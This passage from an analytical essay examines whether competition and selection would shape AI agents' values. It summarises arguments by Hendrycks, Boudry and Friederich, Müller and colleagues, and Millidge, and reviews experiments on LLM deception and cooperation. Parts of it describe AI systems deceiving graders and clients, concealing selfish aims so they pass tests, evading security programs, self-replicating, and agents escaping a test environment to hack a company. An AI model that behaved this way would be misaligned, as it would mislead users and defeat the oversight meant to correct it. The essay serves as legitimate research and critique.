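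An agent with no absolute rules may still object to the harm that winning does. Suppose the most profitable business leaves pools of standing water, where mosquitoes breed. With every $1,000 of profit, the charity's agent can buy nets that prevent ten cases of malaria, but the pools cause four. Copying the collector's agent then prevents a net six cases instead of ten. If the pools cause twelve cases, the charity's agent should avoid the business. The collector's agent has the advantage because it doesn't count these cases.

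Agents that look after vulnerable beings need additional resources. An AI that protects people has to provide clean air and food and guard against disease, whereas an AI that protects stamps needs only a dry vault. A rival can also threaten the people, and the AI may be unable to threaten anything the rival values as much. The AI could use its resources the way its rival does only by leaving the people unprotected.

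An agent can also save resources by not caring whether its successors share its goals. Computers can store several copies of a goal and correct errors by comparing them, so exact copying should take few resources. It is harder to make sure that a system keeps its goals while it learns and redesigns itself. If the necessary checks use 0.1% of an agent's resources each period, a rival that skips them will have about 1.6 times as many resources after 500 periods. But the rival may lose its original goal in the process, so this kind of selection favours agents that don't care whether their goals change, without favouring any particular goal.

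Some values spread because people find them appealing. An agent that wants everyone to be rich can win allies by stating its goal honestly. An agent that wants to fill the world with stamps would have to lie to make the same appeal, and to hide its real goal from anyone it recruited.

Finally, an agent that acts without much reflection may claim contested resources before a more careful one has decided what to do. The hasty agent may be making a mistake by its own standards, for instance by adopting a plan whose consequences would appal it if it thought about them. A careful agent can't match its speed without giving up some reflection. Fast prediction would reduce this disadvantage, but some moral questions may take a long time to answer even for an agent that predicts quickly.

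These asymmetries don't always favour bad values. The collector's agent might refuse to deal in forgeries, or have a frail collector to look after. So the failures of strategy stealing show that values can affect which agents win, but not that the worst values will win.

### Why evolution favours some impatience

Animals want food and sex for their own sake, although natural selection favours these desires only because they lead to descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why animals don't simply want descendants. An animal has too few offspring to learn from their number which choices work. In one example, the better of two options produces two offspring two-thirds of the time and one otherwise, while the worse option produces two only one-third of the time and one otherwise. An animal that tries each once and then commits to the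 more successful one, choosing at random after a tie, will pick the worse option a third of the time. An inherited preference for the better option avoids this mistake because it reflects the results of many earlier generations.

Natural selection has therefore turned useful means into final goals. This makes it more plausible that competition could produce agents that want growth for its own sake, although developers who specify goals directly could avoid this.

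Selection also shapes how animals weigh the present against the future. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, analyse this by asking when it pays to delay a birth. Suppose a population grows by a factor φ each period and an individual survives each period with probability S. A parent that waits may die first. If it survives, the population will have grown in the meantime, so one child will make up a smaller share of it. Delay is worthwhile only if

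births later / births now > φ / S

Selection leads individuals to discount future births at a rate equal to the logarithm of φ / S, which is the growth rate plus the death rate. If a population grows by 1% a year and loses 2% of its members to death, individuals should discount future births by about 3% a year.

In the market model, by contrast, a higher discount factor always improves a trader's survival index. The two models differ because a trader that postpones consumption has more money to invest, whereas an animal that postpones a birth loses the grandchildren that the child could have produced in the meantime. The traders in the basic market model also live forever, so they can't die before consuming what they have saved.

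An AI agent that can copy itself may face both kinds of selection. If so, it would do best to make copies early, as long as they earn more resources than they use, and to wait until later to spend resources on its final goal.

Animals and people can also save resources for their descendants. *Natural selection and saving*, a blog post about research by Hansson and Stuart, reports that selection should then favour the saving rate that allows the highest steady level of consumption across generations. Any higher rate would leave every generation with less to consume. People in rich Western countries save much less than the model implies, so it doesn't predict modern behaviour well.

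Researchers have also tried to predict how impatient people should be. In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Rogers (1994) calculated that long-term interest rates should be about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on that paper, accepted his basic approach but showed that the figure doesn't follow from it. According to Robson and Samuelson, some studies find that people discount the future by 12% to 20% a year. Yet death rates among hunter-gatherers range from about 1% a year at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and average population growth over the past two million years was close to zero. Deaths and growth together would therefore explain only a small part of that impatience.

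### Risks that strike everyone at once

Robson and Samuelson attribute part of the gap to disasters that affect a whole population, such as epidemics and droughts. If a disaster kills the same fraction of every age group, it doesn't change the ratio of early breeders' descendants to late breeders', so late breeders who fell behind while the population was growing don't catch up. Selection can therefore favour the impatience suited to a fast-growing population even if repeated disasters keep long-run growth near zero.

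Robson and Robalino give an example in which women can have children between the ages of 15 and 45, with a 15% chance of a daughter each year. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. If instead 2% of people die in an ordinary year, and a disaster kills 97% of the population in one year out of a hundred, long-run growth is about zero and a person's average risk of death is about 3% a year, but selection still favours discounting at 5.5%. Such a disaster sounds extreme, but they cite genetic evidence that the human ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. Their account explains moderate impatience but not discount rates of 12% to 20%. Some experiments also produce rates well above 5%, but Robson and Robalino doubt that these reflect behaviour outside the laboratory.

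Disasters that affect some ages more than others can also make discount rates change with age. Robson and Samuelson find that, under plausible conditions, discount rates fall as individuals get older. This decline doesn't make anyone reverse a plan, because the rate depends on age and not on how soon a reward will arrive. Netzer's *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (2009) offers an evolutionary explanation of why some people do reverse their plans, such as those who always intend to start saving next month.

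Netzer argues that the feelings that guide choice should be most sensitive where animals choose often and mistakes do the most harm. If an animal usually chooses between places where it can find four to six berries an hour, telling those amounts apart matters more than telling 20 from 22. Its satisfaction should therefore follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the usual range and flatter on either side. Such an animal will tend to avoid risks when it is doing well and take them when it is doing badly.

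Natural selection should also make animals more averse to risks they share than to risks they face separately, even when each individual's odds are the same. Suppose every member of a population has an average of either 2 or 0.4 offspring, with equal probability. If each individual's result is independent, a large population grows by 20% a generation, so 1,000 individuals become about 38,000 after 20 generations. If a single coin toss decides the result for everyone in each generation, the typical growth factor is √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.89, because growth multiplies across good and bad generations. The 1,000 individuals then typically shrink to about 107.

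Robatto and Szentes challenged this conclusion in 2013 by showing that the difference disappears if births and deaths happen continuously and at rates that don't depend on age. But Robson and Robalino report that the difference generally returns when these rates depend on age, as they do for any animal that must mature before it can breed. Shared risk is then usually the worse of the two.

An experiment by Oprea and Robalino, which Robson and Robalino describe, tested whether people make the same distinction. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height, and earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack but nothing if it hit. On their own, participants stacked an average of 19.5 boxes, although 25 would have earned the most on average. They took slightly less risk when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people. The extra caution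 disappeared when a bad result for the others tended to be good for the participant. The effect was small, about the size of the usual difference in risk-taking between men and women, but it is hard to explain if people care only about their own odds.

Copies of an AI agent win or lose together if they all make the same bet. Suppose that in each round a group of copies can either take a safe gain of 10% or make a bet that is equally likely to double its wealth or cut it to 40% of its previous level. After 20 rounds, betting every time multiplies the group's wealth by 38 on average, while the safe option multiplies it by 6.7. An altruist that wants to save as many lives as possible on average should bet, because rare runs of luck would make the group rich enough to save an enormous number of people. But the bet leaves the group richer than the safe option only about 13% of the time. Selection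 will therefore usually favour cautious agents, and the altruist could copy them only by giving up the strategy it expects to save the most lives.

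## Would competition make AI systems selfish, docile or cooperative?

If selection can act on an agent's patience and its attitude to risk, it can probably also act on how the agent treats others. Several writers have predicted the result, and they disagree mainly because they assume different things will do the selecting. Those who expect selfish AI systems think rivalry between companies, armies and eventually the systems themselves will determine which systems spread, while those who expect docile ones think people will keep choosing. A more hopeful view is that AI systems will have to deal with one another, and that cooperative ones will do best.

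### Why selection might favour selfishness

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A male lion that kills cubs fathered by his rivals leaves more offspring, because a lioness with young cubs is slow to mate again. The lion doesn't have to know this for the behaviour to spread. Hendrycks also counts many cases in which an AI takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job. That makes his definition very broad, since word processors replaced typists without endangering anyone. His alarming conclusions depend on narrower traits, such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting being switched off.

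He argues that companies will favour these traits without wanting them. Suppose a firm's AI writes good advertisements for a year under close supervision. Checking its work starts to look wasteful, so the firm stops, then gives the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep a person in charge of every decision are slower and lose business. The firm now sees only the AI's results, so it decides whether to keep the AI based on those alone.

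Some users will also give their agents weaker rules. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can do, and more. Suppose an illegal shortcut is worth $100, and regulators catch a tenth of offenders, who lose the gain and pay a fine of $500. The shortcut then earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or $40 on average. If regulators caught a quarter of offenders, the shortcut would lose $50 on average, and the less scrupulous agent would obey the law. If that agent judges the risks correctly, it can earn less than its law-abiding rival only if customers can tell the two apart and prefer the honest one.

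Altruism exists in nature, so Hendrycks asks whether the processes that produced it would also make AI systems kind to people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and he expects very capable AI systems to have about as little use for people. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives, follows a simple rule:

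relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one-half, so selection favours an animal giving up one offspring to help a sibling only if the sibling then has more than two extra. Two identical copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favour one copy helping another whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. An AI and a person have a relatedness of about zero. (Hendrycks prints the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Selection between groups doesn't help people either, unless groups that include them outcompete groups made up only of AI systems.

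Hendrycks also does not rely on intelligent systems reasoning their way to morality. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that the AI acts on them. An AI that decided to maximise total pleasure might replace people with beings that need less space and energy.

This is a strong argument that AI systems won't come to care about people the way people came to care about one another. But dogs became friendly to people in a different way, because people bred them.

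### Why AI development might resemble domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this tells us little about which traits will evolve. They use a framework that Godfrey-Smith set out in 2009. It places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely each one resembles a textbook case of natural selection. AI development differs from the textbook case on several of them:

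| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of genes | Unclear, but often changes that designers make on purpose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Partly from rivals, since companies borrow ideas |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

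Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if new variants arise at random, whoever chooses among them decides which traits spread. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, but they reply that this difference determines whether the survivors are selfish. Dog breeding and life in the wild both meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, and most dogs are friendly.

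Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. An AI that began to copy itself without supervision would have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition between feral AI systems would be very dangerous.

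Boudry and Friederich doubt that commercial pressure will undo domestication. Aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. For example, the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that led to costly settlements, which contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a plane crash is obvious, whereas many people who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o probably didn't notice anything wrong with it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI can fail in more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand its workings less well.

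Domestication doesn't guarantee docility either. If an army selected AI weapons for deadliness, the weapons would still count as domesticated, as fighting dogs do. So the theory predicts that AI systems will have whatever traits people reward, and that they will be docile only if people want docility and can recognise it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a more specific reason to expect submissive systems. It argues that organisms have values of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. An animal that dislikes bitter berries, for example, spits them out before they can poison it. AI systems don't have to find their own electricity, so natural selection has not given them a similar urge to survive. Users select them for usefulness instead, which the paper predicts will make them submissive and flattering. It describes chatbots that encourage people's delusions as a greater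 concern than AI systems that want power.

This argument assumes that someone else pays to run the AI systems. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents left when they ran out of money, so selection could favour anything that kept them solvent. If AI agents have to buy their own computing power from their earnings, they will face some of the same pressure that gave animals an urge to survive.

### The dispute over control

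In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that people may lose control of AI systems even if they control the systems' breeding at first. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their paper, they distrust the comparison with farm animals. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield, but AI developers select for intelligence, which helps a system to deceive people and escape.

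Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far surpass human grandmasters and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program can only choose moves. A reader's comment on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a more relevant case, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident suggests that people who select for ability can weaken their own control without meaning to. It isn't evidence of evolved selfishness, because nobody had bred those agents to survive in the wild.

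The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also reports the scientists' warning that imperfect control selects for ways around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a security program deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents each round but only half of a rare variant that hides better, and the survivors then multiply. The ratio of variant to ordinary agents grows 50-fold each round, so a variant that starts as one agent in a million will be in the majority after four rounds. If the program deleted only 10% of ordinary agents and 5% of the variant, this would take about 256 rounds. Strict controls can therefore select quickly for whatever they miss, unless they wipe out the whole population first.

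Boudry accepts this point about agents that have already gone feral. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but also that humans wiped out several species of large animals.

The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that once a developer has published a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can copy and modify it. Some of them will select for models that hold users' attention or attack computers. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will end up alike. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but an AI that a human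 bred for fraud still harms the people it defrauds. On this point, the two sides disagree more about what to call the process than about the values it may produce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare but catastrophic failures. A system that passes 10,000 independent tests could still fail about three times in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With a million uses a day, that would mean about 300 failures a day.

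Boudry responds that dog breeders also succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genes. But a capable AI, unlike a dog, may know what its breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich had already considered systems that hide their selfish aims in order to pass selection. They object that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument nearly assumes its conclusion. They have a fair point that deception doesn't explain where selfishness comes from. Still, random variation or training on human text could introduce a little selfishness. If developers then removed every selfish system they caught, the systems that hid their selfishness best would remain.

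Boudry also argues that language models only appear to deceive. Real deception, in the biological sense, benefits the deceiver, and he thinks a released model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of most individual conversations, but in training, an answer that fools the grader strengthens whatever in the model produced it.

He is more persuasive about the evidence. To show that deception had evolved, researchers would have to find that deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations and passed on the trait. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so, but they accept that evolution didn't produce this ability. Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents contained.

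### Cooperation between equals

In a December 2025 talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the assumption that fierce competition removes every value except growth. Plankton compete intensely in nearly uniform water, yet many kinds survive. When one species becomes very common, others gain more by evolving ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. A similar effect allows optimistic and accurate traders to coexist in Borovička's model.

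Millidge argues that human values also came out of competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't, so selection favoured affection, which holds alliances together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Societies then condensed what they had learned into general rules, such as "don't steal". He thinks that competing AI systems might develop similar values under similar conditions:

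- No agent is powerful enough to ignore all the others.
- Agents can gain by trading with one another.
- They meet repeatedly, remember what happened and learn one another's reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to reach agreements.
- Cheating is possible, but others can punish it.
- Agents can't work out exactly when betrayal would pay, so they rely on general rules.

A simple game shows why power and memory matter. Suppose two agents each earn 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5 that round, but the partner never cooperates with it again. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, continued cooperation is at least as profitable as cheating when

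3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

This is true whenever δ is at least one-half. If one agent is strong enough to take 4 per round from a partner that no longer cooperates, the last term becomes 4δ / (1 − δ), and the condition can never hold, however likely the two are to meet again. An agent whose partners forget its past behavior also has no reason to stop cheating, because it can earn 5 every time.

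AI systems may meet some of these conditions better than people. They can have excellent memories, exchange information quickly and perhaps inspect one another's internal states, which would make cheating difficult. But a few systems might become far more powerful than the rest. Two AIs that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, might also find it harder to trade than people, who want many things. And an AI that can calculate the best moment to betray its partners doesn't need a rule against betrayal. Millidge allows that such systems might have no values in the ordinary sense, even if a good moment to betray their partners never came.

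One comment on the talk distinguishes caring about a friend for their own sake from finding friendly behaviour useful. People drop useful habits quickly when their circumstances change. Someone who always asked their parents for lifts as a child stops when this no longer works well. Cooperation might likewise be only an instrumental goal for an AI, which could drop it just as easily. Competition could then make the charity's agent and the stamp collector's agent equally cooperative while leaving their final goals open.

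Natural selection probably made humans want friendship for its own sake, as it did food and sex, because one animal has too little experience to learn what works. An AI that can plan far ahead, or learn from the experience of a million copies, may have less need for such built-in goals.

Other comments doubt that cooperation between AI systems would include people. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but one commenter says a world of only companies would be dead. Another, who defends much of the talk, accepts that people might be left out. Hendrycks also thinks AI systems could well develop reciprocity among themselves. So his prediction and Millidge's could both come true if AI systems cooperate closely with one another and neglect everyone else.

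### What the human case shows

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think that they have more reason to look after their own children than a stranger's, that they should return favours, and that those who harm others deserve punishment. These attitudes tended to help our ancestors leave more descendants than the opposite attitudes would have. Street suggested that if humans had evolved to live more like lions, men might have felt obliged at times to kill other males' offspring.

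Street contrasts this with how selection acts on some ordinary beliefs. Believing that a tiger is dangerous helps people survive because the tiger really is dangerous. Believing that parents should feed their children helps because it gets children fed, and this explanation holds whether or not there is any independent moral truth. Street concludes that if such truths existed, evolved attitudes would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. David Enoch replies that the match would be less of a coincidence if survival is good, because selection for attitudes that aid survival would then push people towards some of those truths.

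Her argument bears on competition between AI systems even if Enoch is right. The human case shows that selection can shape values through the conduct they produce, even if there is nothing for those values to be accurate about. So competition doesn't necessarily leave final goals open just because accuracy can't favour one over another.

Human evolution is weaker evidence about which values AI systems would acquire. Humans evolved among others of roughly equal strength and depended on their parents for years. Another comment on Millidge's talk points out that this history made people kind to their friends but also left them willing to treat many other animals badly. A further comment questions whether selection settles the details even of cooperative values. It suggests another tool-using, social species might have had instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Both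 legs work for walking, and many different sets of values might be equally good at keeping a group together.

### Telling the predictions apart

Higher scores on alignment tests wouldn't settle whether AI systems are being domesticated. Boudry cites evidence that successive models have scored higher, and describes this as domestication working. But scores would also rise if developers were selecting systems that recognise tests and behave well in them. Researchers would need to compare how successive generations behave in obvious tests and in situations the systems take to be real. If deception became rarer in both, domestication would be the better explanation. If it became rarer only in the obvious tests, developers would be selecting for concealment, as Müller and colleagues fear.

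Hendrycks's account implies that stronger competition should make AI systems more selfish even when people's preferences stay the same. Researchers could test this by comparing two similar industries, only one of which requires a person to approve important decisions. If agents with weaker rules took over the industry without that requirement, even though its customers and managers disliked them, that would be good evidence that competition was overriding human choice. If they spread only where buyers wanted them, Boudry and Friederich's account would fit the evidence better.

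To test Millidge's account, researchers could let equally powerful agents interact until they cooperated, then make them anonymous so that cheating no longer harmed their reputations. Given time to learn the new conditions, agents that had cooperated only as a means to something else should start to cheat, and should do so more than agents that valued cooperation for its own sake. The researchers could then introduce a weaker party that had nothing to offer and could not retaliate, since people might one day be in that position.

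Which account is most relevant could also change over time. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, not only the model's abilities, to find out when it has become able to evolve. One simple measure would be the share of new AI copies that no person had approved. While that share is close to zero, people still act as breeders, choosing which systems are copied. If it rose, predictions about which systems were likely to spread would have to rely less on human preferences and more on the agents' ability to obtain computing power and avoid deletion.

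## What conduct has competition produced in experiments with AI agents?

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by letting language models compete in simulations. The agents became more deceptive in some experiments and more cooperative in others. The main difference seems to be whether anyone could detect bad conduct and respond to it.

A change in conduct isn't always a change in values. If the stamp collector's agent starts to exaggerate the condition of its stamps because buyers can't check, it has changed its tactics. To show that its values had changed, researchers would need evidence that it now had a different goal. For example, it might keep exaggerating after buyers had learned to check, even though it understood that this lost money.

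### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but need 21 days, while a senior one would need 10 days but charge $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only the bidders' messages. It also plays an auditor, which compares each message with the bidder's private details and counts the false claims.

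After a session of five rounds, an agent reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions. When the original instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one revision, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more often, and the share of their turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

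The increase in wins may be much less impressive than it looks. The earlier win rates come from contests in which each bidder sent a single message, and the two bidders' rates add up to only 4% to 12%, so the client must usually have rejected both. In the researchers' live debates, the two rates always add up to 100%. If the contests after revision also always had a winner, a bidder no better than its rival would win half of them, and GPT-5's 48% would be no improvement.

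The figures for falsehoods are also hard to interpret. If a bidder sends only one message per session, the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one, but the paper reports 64% of turns and 94% of sessions for GPT-5 before revision. By the paper's session figures, the agents made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, so competition at most strengthened a tendency they already had.

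Lying worked because it had no consequences and the client had nothing to check the claims against. A developer who promised the shop in 14 days never had to deliver it, and no later client was told about the promise. Two people who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of bidder 96% of the time, so GPT-4o wasn't unusually easy to fool as a client.

The researchers then studied three models more closely in ten of the scenarios, with permission to deceive. They encouraged some agents to deceive and told others not to lie. The agents told not to lie also won often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest. But these agents still weren't honest by the auditor's count. Only about 40% of their turns contained falsehoods, yet Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The paper attributes the higher number to greater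 rhetorical effort, although it defines the measure as a count of distinct deceptive claims.

Agents also applied strategies developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine when guided towards deception, while Qwen won about two-thirds of the time when guided towards honesty. This makes sense because a deceptive bidder can promise any client exactly what that client wants, but an honest one has to find a real advantage in each case.

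Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most of a population uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't displace it. Their experiment couldn't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population in which strategies could spread or die out.

They also asked the agents to judge their own honesty. Agents given no guidance or guided towards honesty recognised all the falsehoods the auditor had found. Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70% when guided towards deception. This resembles the self-deception Trivers described, but an agent that has just read that ethics come second to victory may instead be applying a looser definition of lying. Kimi, for instance, admitted giving misleading information but called it bluffing, a normal part of bargaining.

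The experiment therefore shows a change of tactics. The researchers told every agent to persuade the client, and the revisions changed how the agents tried to do this without changing the model's weights or giving it a different goal.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to produce messages like the more popular one. In a second method, which usually worked better, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

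They tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for claims that misrepresented the source. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
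| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, where training nearly tripled the rate of disinformation. In one case, a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so approval and accuracy don't have to conflict, even when the audience can't check what it reads.

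The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look stronger than the detailed results do. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the share it marked as misleading ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a difference this small could easily be noise. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

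El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic details such as age and income, instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the effect of competition depends on the audience.

In the same study, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show that the false claims were responsible. In the sales task, Qwen made more false claims after training but its win rate barely rose, so those claims may have been a side effect of a change in style.

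The models made these claims even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Because the training changed their weights, the habit could persist in later conversations, unlike a tactic that an agent has only written into its instructions. But the habit isn't evidence that the models have a new final goal. A model trained to write appealing descriptions may add that a watch case is made of silicone because such details are common in popular pitches, without aiming to deceive the buyer. El and Zou could have tested for a new goal by giving the trained models an audience that rewarded accuracy, or a task with no audience.

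### Cooperation between pairs of agents

Selection can also act on how agents treat one another. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) gave 12 agents 10 units of a resource each and paired them at random for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give away any amount, and its partner received double. No two agents met twice, so nobody could repay a gift directly. But donors could see how much their partner had recently given to someone else, and could reward generosity.

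The richer half of the agents then survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Those running GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash became little more cooperative overall. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the Claude agents had started by giving away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference at the start may therefore have determined whether cooperation grew.

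Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend their own resources to destroy some of a partner's. The option helped the Claude agents, which almost never used it. The Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources.

It isn't clear how much of the change was due to selection. When copying is inexact, the Price equation has a second term:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w + average change from parent to offspring

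Suppose agents give away 40% on average, the survivors give 42%, and newcomers who have read the survivors' strategies give 48%. With equal numbers of survivors and newcomers, the new average is 45%. Selection accounts for two percentage points of the increase, and the newcomers' rewriting of the strategies accounts for the other three. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They couldn't rule out the kind of mutation bias that Pilgrim and colleagues checked for using random removals.

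The researchers also told the agents in the donation game that the best half would survive, and instructed them to finish with as many units as possible. Giving was therefore a means to that end, and the more elaborate strategies that evolved were better tactics for the same goal.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models and a different game. No exact replication with newer models seems to exist. Four models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier game about cheating (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if neither does). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Populations of 12 agents with these attitudes then competed. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each run continued until only one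 attitude was left.

When the three attitudes started with equal numbers of agents, the cooperative attitude won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude for the other two. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini's results show why the aggressive attitude did poorly. Its aggressive agents earned only about 1 per round against any opponent because the others stopped cooperating with them, while its cooperative agents earned 3 from one another.

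Mistakes removed most of this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, an accident could look like betrayal and lead to retaliation. From equal numbers, the aggressive attitude then won 14% to 40% of runs, which is fairly close to chance. Starting with eight aggressive agents out of 12, it won 52% to 77%. These figures sound alarming, but chance alone would give 67%, and only three of the twelve combinations exceeded that. (The paper's text counts two, but its table includes a third at 70%.)

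GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in this study, whereas GPT-4o was the least cooperative in the donation game. This study used a different game and newer models, so either change, or both, could explain the different result. Zúñiga Bolívar also generated only one set of strategies for each model, and another set might rank the models differently.

He also found that, in games without mistakes, aggressive agents that started in the majority won 59% of runs instead of 12% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies. But these agents also became much less aggressive. Their earnings against one another rose from 1 to 2.4 per round, which is possible only if they cooperated much of the time. The agents did better by adopting more cooperative tactics, and the attitude that the researchers had assigned to them survived as a result, roughly as the strategy-stealing assumption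 predicts.

### Larger groups

Cooperation did much worse in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Their agents played one of three games in groups of four or 64. Each person compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

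In one of the games, each agent could keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group. Each agent gets 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 in a group of four, where it gets back half of its unit, and by about 0.97 in a group of 64, where it gets back about 0.03.

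| Game | Concerned for the group, groups of 4 | Concerned for the group, groups of 64 | Total earnings, groups of 4 | Total earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The first two columns of figures give the final share of agents told to be concerned for the group. The last two give total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

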